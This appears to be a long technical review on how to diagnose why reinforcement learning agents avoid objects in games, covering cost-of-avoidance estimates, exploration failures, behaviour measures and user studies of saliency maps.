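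If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the cost of avoiding an object o is

cost(o) = max J(π) − J(agent)

where the maximum is over policies that use o. A positive cost means the agent missed an opportunity. If the cost is zero or negative, avoiding the object did no harm.

"Use" needs a threshold, such as touching the object in at least half of all episodes. Otherwise a policy that touches a harmful object once in a million episodes would count as using it, and the return lost by avoiding that object would come out near zero instead of clearly negative. The policies in the comparison should also receive the same inputs as the agent. If they receive more information, the estimate will include return the agent loses because of its limited inputs.

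A weak agent can earn much less than the best policy for reasons unrelated to the object. Suppose an agent earns 4, the best policy that leaves a coin alone earns 7, and the best policy that takes it earns 8. The agent falls short by 4, but the coin accounts for only 1 of that. When researchers can find both of these best policies, it helps to report the gap between them as well.

### A classroom example with an exact answer

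In a small environment, a researcher can calculate exactly how much reward an agent misses. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent starts in one corner of a 5 by 5 grid and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits lie four steps from the start. The goal gives +10, a pit gives −10, every other step gives −0.1, and reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode. Students can edit these rewards. When the reward for a pit is +5, the agent ends up in a pit in all 10 training runs.

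It looks as if the agent is doing what the new reward encourages. To check, Jueng computed the best possible policy by value iteration, which repeats the update

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

for every state until the values stop changing. Here s′ is the next state and γ is 0.95. From the start, the two routes are worth

goal: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38

pit: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × 5 = 4.00

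The best policy still goes to the goal, so the agent loses 2.38 by avoiding it. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng also tried a pit reward of 20, and the agent again went to a pit in all 10 runs, which was the correct choice at that reward.

| Pit reward | Best return by way of the goal | Best return by way of a pit | Cost of avoiding the goal | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
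| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | 2.38 | Exploration failure |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | −10.48 | Badly written reward |

With a reward of 5, every training episode ended in a pit. The pits are closer than the goal and end the episode, so the agent never learned what the goal was worth. As in the hot stove effect, the agent lacks the experience that would correct its behavior, although here the cause was a good early outcome rather than a bad one. With a reward of 20, the agent solved the problem it was given, and whoever wrote the reward made the mistake.

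The two faults need different fixes. More exploration could help the first agent but would only make the second more certain of its choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise lists exploration failures separately from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Jueng admits to first mistaking the exploration failure for reward hacking. An attribution map would probably not have prevented the mistake, because a network trained with either reward would favour the pit.

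The diagnosis can also depend on discounting. With a pit reward of 9, the discounted return is 7.43 for the pit and 6.38 for the goal. Without discounting, the pit is worth 8.7 and the goal 9.3. An agent trained on discounted return would be right to choose the pit, but its undiscounted return would be 0.6 points lower than if it had chosen the goal.

### Estimating the cost in larger games

Value iteration has to update every state, which is impossible in most video games. A researcher can instead look for a policy that uses the object and earns more reward than the agent does.

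The quickest way to estimate the object's value is forced use, in which a script steers the agent to the object and then hands control back. The researcher compares the return with that of ordinary episodes from the same starting positions. This can underestimate the object's value, because an agent that has never held a key, for example, may not have learned how to use one.

Retraining gives the agent a chance to learn. The researcher adds a bonus b for touching the object,

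r′ = r + b × (1 at the first contact in an episode, otherwise 0)

and then measures the new policy's return without the bonus. Paying it only once per episode stops the agent from touching the object over and over. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) uses the same separation, training an agent with extra rewards for subgoals but judging the result by the original rewards. A second copy of the agent should receive the same amount of extra training without the bonus, since more training alone might raise the return.

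A contact bonus has no effect if the agent never makes contact. In Jueng's grid, a bigger reward at the goal would have changed nothing in those 10 runs, because the agent never reached the goal. Rewarding partial progress or starting episodes near the goal would be more likely to work.

A researcher may also already have a second agent or a human player that uses the object. But if that player earns more, the difference may come from other skills. Training two agents that differ only in the bonus avoids most of this problem.

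Finally, the agent's training record may contain episodes in which it used the object by chance and did well. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes a similar estimate, which compares a policy with the best experience it has generated. If the record contains good episodes that the final policy cannot match, exploration is probably not the main problem. But the best episodes may just be lucky. An option that gives 4 or −1 points with equal chance averages 15 points over ten rounds, while the luckiest of several thousand attempts will probably reach 40. Averaging over many replays of the same choices gives a fairer figure.

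Each of these methods finds a policy that uses the object, but not necessarily the best one, so it gives a lower bound on the return the agent loses by avoiding the object. These methods can show that the agent missed an opportunity, but failing to find a better policy does not show that none exists. Ruling out a better policy requires an exact solution or an argument from the rules, like the one for Pong with two balls, where the scoring limited how much the neglected ball could be worth.

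### An agent that hid and an agent that stopped shooting

*Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (Mukherji, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases of avoidance in a war game. An earlier version of the game appears in *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues, 2023). Two teams start from bases on an 8 by 8 grid with impassable mountains. A team wins by reaching the enemy's base or eliminating the enemy's agents. Each agent has three bullets and can move, shoot or do nothing. One team learns by deep Q-learning. The other follows a fixed rule of shooting until it runs out of bullets, then usually moving towards the enemy's base.

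The researchers ran the game on a logic program that records a rule trace, a list of which rule took effect at each time step and what it changed. One entry might show that the red agent moved down at step 16 because it had chosen to and the square below was free. From these traces, they noticed that the agent was hiding behind the mountains instead of trying to win. When they cut the penalty for getting shot from 400 to 200, the agent learned what they describe as a more balanced policy.

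They give no scores from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether hiding had cost the agent any return. A rough calculation shows how it could have been the right choice. Winning earned 250 and losing cost 250. Suppose only one of the listed rewards applies at the end of a game, a hiding agent always loses its base, and an agent in the open wins with probability p and otherwise gets shot. Ignoring the small cost of each move, leaving cover pays at the higher penalty only if

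250p − 400(1 − p) > −250

which requires p to be above 23%. At a penalty of 200, leaving cover always pays, because getting shot is then less costly than losing the base.

An agent with little chance of winning in the open might have hidden because the reward made hiding the best policy. An agent with a better chance might have hidden because a few early shots taught it to avoid the open. Halving the penalty could fix either problem, so its success doesn't show which one the agent had. The researchers could have distinguished the two by scoring the balanced policy under the old penalty. If it earned more than the hiding agent, then hiding was not the best policy even under the original reward.

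The second agent avoided shooting altogether. The researchers had penalized it for trying to shoot with no bullets left, and they lowered the penalty to 10 after seeing that higher values had this effect. The penalty was supposed to discourage only useless shots, but it discouraged all of them, probably because the agent's inputs did not include its own remaining ammunition. The inputs were the positions of the agent, its opponent and the nearest bullet, and the number of enemy bullets in play.

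If the agent cannot tell a loaded gun from an empty one, it learns a single value for both. Suppose shooting is worth +40 on average with a bullet, and half of the agent's attempts come after the bullets have run out. With a penalty of 10, an attempt is worth (40 − 10)/2 = 15 on average. With a penalty of 200, it is worth (40 − 200)/2 = −80, so the agent does better by not shooting. Adding the ammunition count to the inputs and restoring the higher penalty would test this explanation.

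The inputs do not include the mountains either. Their positions never change, so the agent can learn which squares are safe from its coordinates alone. A map of these inputs could never highlight the mountains, even though the agent used them as cover. The researchers found both faults by looking at what the agents did.

### Counting visits

Before interpreting a map, a researcher should count the frames in which the object is in view, the times the agent comes within reach of it, and the times the agent touches it. An agent that often comes within reach but never touches the object is a better candidate for learned avoidance than one that never gets close.

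If the agent never touches the object in n independent episodes, we can be 95% confident that the true contact rate is below about 3/n, or roughly 1% for 300 episodes. As with the moved coin in CoinRun, we also need to compare the count with a baseline, such as the number of contacts the agent makes when the object is invisible.

The training record matters as much as the finished agent's behaviour. An agent that often touched the object at first and then stopped had some experience to learn from, good or bad, but one that never touched it cannot have learned from contact that the object is bad. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls the general problem "coverage". Most algorithms learn from data collected by their current policy, and these data are not guaranteed to be enough to improve it.

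Random actions may not provide the missing data. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) analyses a problem of size N in which an agent that relies on occasional random actions needs a number of episodes that grows like 2ᴺ. An agent that explores with a consistent plan throughout each episode can expect to succeed within 2N episodes. For N = 20, that is about a million episodes compared with 40. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a practical case in which an agent learning to adjust another algorithm's settings got stuck in poor policies. None of the random-action rates tried, from 20% to 50%, solved the problem.

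### Starting the agent beside the object

If the agent never reaches an object, a researcher can start an episode next to it. If the agent then takes the object and earns more reward as a result, it has no aversion to the object and was only failing to reach it. If it walks away, its behavior is harder to interpret.

In Jueng's tests with the original rewards and 50,000 training episodes, the agent's preferred action was optimal in 98.5% of states on average. The errors were all in states far from the start, which the agent rarely visited. A network can behave even more erratically in such states, because training on other states keeps changing its weights. An agent that walks away from an object in an unfamiliar room may therefore have learned nothing about the object.

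Starting the agent near the goal also changes how much reward it loses by avoiding the goal, because it no longer has to make the journey. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of 5, an agent on the square to the left of the goal could get 10 by stepping onto it, or 4.32 by walking to the nearest pit. Avoiding the goal from there loses 5.68, compared with 2.38 from the normal start. The loss from the game's real starting positions is what matters for the agent's performance.

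Training can also include forced starts, to give the agent the experience it lacks. *Curious Explorer* (2021) tests a method that starts training episodes in states reached by a separate exploration policy. On tasks with a long series of traps before the only reward, the method greatly improved one learning algorithm, TRPO, but another, REINFORCE, earned no reward with or without it. On short versions of the tasks, the method made no apparent difference. If an agent keeps avoiding an object after training beside it, the learning algorithm may be the cause, and the object may still be worth having.

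### Avoidance as a number

Contacts depend on where the agent goes. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring a behaviour directly from the policy. It defines a behaviour measure as any function m that turns a policy into a single number, which is larger when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The behaviour must consist of actions, recur across episodes, come in degrees and apply to a limited set of situations.

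In their examples, m is an average over a fixed set of observations D. For tailgating, D contains scenes in which the car is close behind another, and

m(π) = average over D of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

where π(slow down | o) is the probability that the car slows down given observation o. Nobody has to run the simulator to compute this, and every policy faces the same scenes.

They also describe measures that compare two observations, which suit avoidance well. Let o₁ be a scene with a coin beside the agent and o₀ the same scene without it:

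m(π) = average of [π(towards the coin's square | o₁) − π(towards that square | o₀)]

If the agent steps towards the square with probability 0.1 when the coin is there and 0.5 when it is not, m is −0.4, and the agent steers around the coin. A value near zero in every pair of scenes would suggest that the agent ignores the coin.

To demonstrate the idea, the researchers trained an agent to drive on a simulated four-lane highway, with rewards for speed and for keeping right and a penalty for collisions. The agent first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and the share of episodes it survived rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over 4 million steps. Then it began to speed up, and collisions increased again because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty. Avoiding speed was a stage in learning, but someone who tested the agent only at that stage might have taken it for a fixed habit.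 The researchers tracked the dangerous driving with a measure based on six hand-picked scenes.

Rachum and colleagues analyse how three existing methods could be adapted to explain why m is high or low, but do not implement any of them. One method identifies the training experiences that pushed the policy towards a behaviour, so it might find the early losses that led an agent to avoid an object. However, it traces effects only within one round of training, so it would miss how those losses kept the agent from collecting other experience later.

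Another method, SVERL-P, calculates Shapley values for the agent's return, but like ordinary maps, it doesn't show what the agent could gain from features it ignores. It measures how much return the agent would lose if its policy could no longer take a feature into account. If the agent already ignores a coin, hiding the coin from the policy doesn't change its return, so the coin scores zero however much it is worth.

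The third method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change to a policy that reaches a chosen return. Adapted to a behaviour measure, it would minimise

|m(π) − m\*| + k × KL(original policy, π)

where m\* is the desired level of the behaviour, KL measures how far the two policies differ, and k sets how much that difference counts. For an agent that avoids coins, this could produce a nearly identical agent that takes them. Running both in the game would then give another lower bound on the cost of avoidance, though nobody appears to have tried it.

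All of this depends on choosing good scenes. Rachum and colleagues note that one driver may start to overtake at 20 metres and another at 10, so someone using only scenes at 20 metres would wrongly conclude that the second never overtakes. They also warn that a policy's actions may be arbitrary in scenes it never visits, which is also a problem with forced starts.

### Studying an agent like an animal

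Someone has to name a behaviour before it can be measured. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* for recording everything an agent does and analysing it with methods used to study animals. Their agents live in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid with food, water and predators, and see only a 9 by 11 window of it. The food is cows that wander out from fixed patches, and an agent that eats them has to wait for more to appear. An agent that dies starts again in a new arena.

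The reward at each step is

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5, and eating more does not increase that, so walking past a cow is not necessarily a missed opportunity. Trained agents ate only about once every 95 steps.

To find out why agents returned to some patches and not others, the researchers fitted a generalised linear model, which estimates how each part of a patch's history separately affects the agent's choice. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently, patches where they had seen more cows and patches where they had eaten less often. They avoided patches where they had met more predators. This last result is better evidence that agents steer around danger than a low visit count would be, because the model accounts for the food supply and several other differences.

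It is still a correlation, and it does not show what the agent loses by avoiding a patch. A patch with many predators may have plenty of food, so staying away could be wise or wasteful. The model also leaves out patches the agent had not yet visited. Agents usually explored most of an arena, so this usually excludes few patches, but it would exclude more for an agent that explored less.

The records also revealed avoidance early in training. Agents at first stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds of training, they changed abruptly and began to travel further, balance food against water and make more tools. One way to measure such a change is the entropy of the agent's position,

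H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time it spends on square s. An agent that divides its time equally among 4 squares has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that uses 16 squares equally has 4. The reward curves showed these changes only in part. In another comparison, agents that could see only ahead of them ended up with similar rewards to agents with an all-round view but searched in very different ways.

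In a 2026 article about the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan suggest that simple games need such analysis less, since an agent that scores well at Pong must know how to return the ball. The Pong agents that scored well but failed against a motionless opponent are a counterexample, so a high score can't replace the analysis, though simple games may need less of it than ForageWorld.

### A worked procedure

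A single test can combine the methods. In an invented example, an agent crosses a maze to an exit worth 10 points and passes a side room with a coin worth 3. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and there is no discounting. The agent takes 20 steps to reach the exit, so it earns 8 points.

1. **Count contacts.** In 300 episodes, the agent sees the coin 240 times, comes within two squares of it 60 times and never touches it. The training record shows 40 contacts, all of them early. The agent has therefore had some experience of the coin. If the record showed none, the next three steps could reveal how the agent reacts to the coin but not that it had learned to avoid it from contact, and the researcher might go straight to the last step.
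2. **Place the agent there.** The researcher starts 100 episodes one square from the coin. The agent picks it up in 10 of them, so distance is not the only obstacle.
3. **Compute maps.** Using frames from these starts and from ordinary play, the researcher attributes the difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and that of stepping towards the coin. The coin has a high attribution. A signed map of the value function shows that the agent expects 0.6 less return when the coin is present. Both results suggest that the agent steers around the coin because it expects harm.
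4. **Alter the object.** With the coin removed, the agent steps onto the empty square in 50 of 100 episodes, compared with 10 when the coin was there. When the researcher moves the coin to another square, the agent avoids that one instead. This confirms that the coin itself affects the agent's choice.
5. **Estimate the cost.** The researcher trains one copy of the agent with a bonus for touching the coin and another for the same time without it, then scores both on the original reward. The first takes a detour of 12 steps and earns 8 + 3 − 1.2 = 9.8, while the second still earns 8. Avoiding the coin costs at least 1.8.

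If the detour took 35 steps, the first copy would earn only 7.5. The contacts, the maps and the response to moving the coin could all stay the same, but the agent would be right to leave the coin alone if there were no shorter way to reach it.

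## Do people who see the maps recognise the faulty agent?

After a map is computed, a person still has to notice that something is wrong and decide what it means. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with participants who are not AI experts.

### Agents that followed hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained faulty agents so that they would know which agents were faulty. For Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, they took an expert agent and added a few pixels at the top of every frame to show its most probable action. In a game with four actions, for example, the values 0, 0, 1, 0 would stand for the third. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's action from the frame, which it could do by using these hint pixels and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from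 the game itself.

The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames. By then, all the agents earned average rewards at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Agents with useful hints attended mainly to the hint pixels, while the control agents attended to objects in the game. The control agents also had pixels at the top of the frame, so the pixels' presence alone cannot explain the difference.

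This is good evidence that a map can reveal a shortcut that doesn't show in the score. It is weaker evidence that a map can show which objects an agent ignores, because in some frames the maps of the hint-following agents highlighted the ball as well. These agents learned by imitating an expert, not from reward. Greydanus and colleagues called the example contrived in a 2017 version of the paper.

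### What the students noticed

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of a hint-following agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they judged which agent had the more robust strategy. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of students.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
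|---|---|---|
| The agent that followed hints | 15 | 8 |
| The control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 21 thought the hint-following agent used the ball, but with maps, 21 correctly named the hint pixels. Only 18 then chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three recognised what the faulty agent was using but did not conclude that its strategy was worse.

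The improvement is encouraging, but everyone saw the maps second. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice. It is also unclear how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, a shift at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the figure would be 6.5%.

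### Choosing the moments to show

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran a larger study with separate groups. They trained three DQN agents to play Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The regular agent's reward followed the game's score. The power pill agent was rewarded only for eating power pills, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while. The fear-ghosts agent had the regular agent's reward plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

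The researchers recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Everyone watched short summaries of the agents' play, but the groups differed in how the researchers had chosen the clips and in whether the clips included LRP maps, shown as green highlighting. Two groups saw clips from randomly chosen moments. The other two saw clips chosen by a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for moments where the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state s as

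I(s) = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value

A moment's importance is the difference between the Q-values of the two best actions, so values of 9 and 4 give an importance of 5, while 9 and 8.9 give only 0.1. The method picks important moments that do not look too similar. Each summary contained five moments, with ten steps before and after each.

In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and chose, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to the agent. They gained points for objects connected to the agent's goal or its main source of information, and lost points for others. In the second task, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. The researchers covered the score display so that participants could not get the answer from it.

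| Clips | Maps? | Average score for choosing objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments helped them more than showing them maps. People who saw important moments were significantly better at choosing objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They were also better at comparing agents, but this difference was significant only without maps.

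Maps did not significantly improve comparison accuracy or scores for written descriptions. The result closest to significance was for comparisons based on random moments, where accuracy was 65% with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important moments, the average description score was also higher with maps, at 2.13 compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). Most of that difference came from people recognising that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

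Maps may have hurt the group that saw random moments, whose object score was half that of the group without maps. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), and a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035. This was one of several comparisons, so the result could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless.

Participants seldom used the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations in the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. Some people in the pilot studies also misread the highlighting. They thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to consider more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important.

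The 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to benefit more from the maps. In the comparison task, those with maps averaged 2.25 or 2.5 correct answers out of three, depending on the group, while those who saw important moments without maps averaged 1.6. But each group had only four or five such participants. The weak results may also be partly due to the maps, which came from the selective version of LRP described earlier and so distinguish poorly between actions.

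An earlier study also found little benefit from maps alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars showing which types of reward the agent expected did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

### Did anyone notice what the agents ignored?

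The Pac-Man study does not show whether people who see the maps recognise the faulty agent. Participants earned a point for saying in their descriptions that an agent ignored the cherries, which are worth 100 points in the game. For the power pill agent, they also earned points for saying that it ignored ghosts or ordinary pills. But Huber and colleagues reported these points only in combination with those for other correct observations. Participants who left cherries out of the most important objects had not necessarily noticed the neglect either, because they could choose at most three of the six objects.

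Choosing clips by importance could also hide an agent's neglect of an object. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left or right, and a cherry lies to the right. An agent that ignores cherries might give the two turns Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9, whether or not the cherry is there. The importance is only 0.1, so the summary would probably leave this moment out, even though turning right would earn 100 points. Clips in which the object is within reach would be better for finding missed opportunities.

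When Greydanus and colleagues read maps of their own Ms. Pac-Man agents, they noticed that several partly trained agents tracked the corridors, whose appearance changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, but not the ghosts. They then checked the reward and found that it was zero when a ghost caught the agent. They thought this gave the agent too little information to learn that ghosts were dangerous.

The experts found a useful question by looking at the maps, but they were examining agents that played badly, and they already knew that a player has to avoid ghosts. Their explanation is also incomplete. As Huber and colleagues point out, an agent can learn to avoid ghosts without an explicit penalty, because it loses future rewards when it is caught. Training the same agents with and without a penalty, and then moving the ghosts, would test the explanation.

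### A mask for each action

A possible response is to make the maps easier to read. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, which trains a second network to produce a separate map, or mask, for every action. Each mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. If s is the frame and mᵢ is the mask for action i, the masked frame is

sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

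where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel and r is a replacement image, usually the game's background. The agent then chooses an action from the masked frame. Its own network stays fixed while the mask network learns to meet three aims:

1. The mask for the chosen action should make the agent prefer that action to the others, and prefer it more strongly than the other masks do.
2. The parts of the frame outside a mask should leave the agent undecided, with equal probabilities for all actions.
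3. The mask should cover only a small part of the frame. Otherwise, the network could meet the other aims by keeping everything.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five earlier methods in six environments. The table shows the percentage of test frames for which masking the frame did not change the agent's choice of action.

| Environment | VisionMask | Best earlier method | SARFA | Blurring method |
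|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 92.2 (Explainer) | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.3 (RISE) | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 (Explainer) | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 (Explainer) | 42.4 | 46.1 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 (Explainer) | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 97.6 (SARFA) | 97.6 | 92.7 |

Explainer, which came closest to VisionMask in most environments, also trains a network to produce masks, but it was designed for image classifiers. VisionMask also scored best in every environment when the researchers uncovered the most important pixels first. When they deleted those pixels first, it scored best everywhere except Mario, where RISE did slightly better.

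VisionMask has an advantage in the table because, unlike SARFA and the blurring method, it is trained to preserve the agent's action. The percentages can also be high even when a method fails on rare actions. In the first version of the paper, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that the masked frames reproduced the agent's choice on Seaquest with 95.3% accuracy, but only 48.8% when each of the game's actions had equal weight. This matters for avoidance if the agent dodges something only occasionally.

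The researchers showed 63 participants nine examples from Mario, Enduro and Seaquest, each with a frame, the agent's action and a VisionMask map. Over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions.

This measures opinion rather than understanding, because participants did not have to predict an action or pick out a faulty agent. A convincing but wrong map might have earned the same approval. An explanation can also improve understanding without satisfying people. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested two methods of producing edited frames that show what would have made an agent act differently. Both helped people understand the agents' strategies, but people were significantly less satisfied with one of them than with no explanation.

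### Why Mario's plants are an easier case

In one example from the VisionMask paper, Mario moves left, away from piranha plants growing out of pipes. The mask highlights the plants, and when the researchers erased them, the agent jumped right instead. The plants clearly influence the agent's choice, so this is a good demonstration of finding an object that an agent avoids.

An object the agent ignores is harder to find because nothing highlights it. If Mario walked past a coin without responding to it, the coin would probably be unhighlighted, like the background. The reader would have to remember that coins are useful and notice that this one was missing from the mask. Even then, the omission might be weak evidence that the agent ignored the coin, because VisionMask favours small masks and, like the reward-matching masks described earlier, can drop an object that has a substitute.

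The three user studies therefore support different conclusions:

| Study | Participants | Did the researchers plant a fault? | Could people guess the answer without maps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | 31 students | Yes, by adding hint pixels | Not reliably. More chose the faulty agent than the control |
| Huber and colleagues | 133 people recruited online | No, but they gave the agents different rewards | Often, if the clips showed important moments |
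| Zuo and colleagues | 63 people | No | Probably in cases like Mario's, where the danger is visible |

Maps helped most in the hint-pixel study, where the agents' behaviour revealed little about which one was faulty. But the fault was also unusually easy to see on a map, because it appeared as a bright patch outside the area of play. None of the studies tested whether people could spot an agent that ignored something useful.

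### Fitting a story to a heatmap

People who know a game can usually think of a reason for an agent to look at a particular object, and the reason may sound convincing even if it is wrong. Greydanus and colleagues studied a strong Pong agent that often won with a shot its opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that it attended mostly to its own paddle before the shot, so they concluded it had memorised a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable.

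The second explanation may be right, but the map does not establish it, because the agent could have been following the ball from memory. Making the opponent less predictable would help to distinguish the two explanations. Atrey and colleagues found in their survey that researchers rarely ran such tests.

A similar problem arises when a map highlights several things and the explanation mentions only some of them. In one Mario frame from the 2024 VisionMask paper, a bush and one of the bricks in Mario's way both had an importance score of 25.23%. Zuo and colleagues attributed the agent's jump to the bricks and supported this by erasing them. They did not describe erasing the bush, which is only scenery to a human player but might have affected the agent.

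Researchers can also favour one explanation of an agent's behaviour when they choose how to make the maps. Zuo and colleagues reported that filling the hidden areas with black or a blur did not give "clear and reasonable" masks, so they used the background instead. This choice scored better in later tests on Mario. But researchers who adjust a method until its maps look sensible may remove the maps that would have shown an agent behaving strangely.

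Agreement between readers is not enough to confirm an interpretation, because people can agree on a wrong one. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants had to identify an agent's goal from four options. With SARFA maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, participants most often thought it was trying to eat dots.

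One safeguard is to turn an explanation drawn from a map into a prediction and test it, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. Numeric attention profiles can also reduce reliance on reading maps by eye, although someone still has to interpret the numbers.
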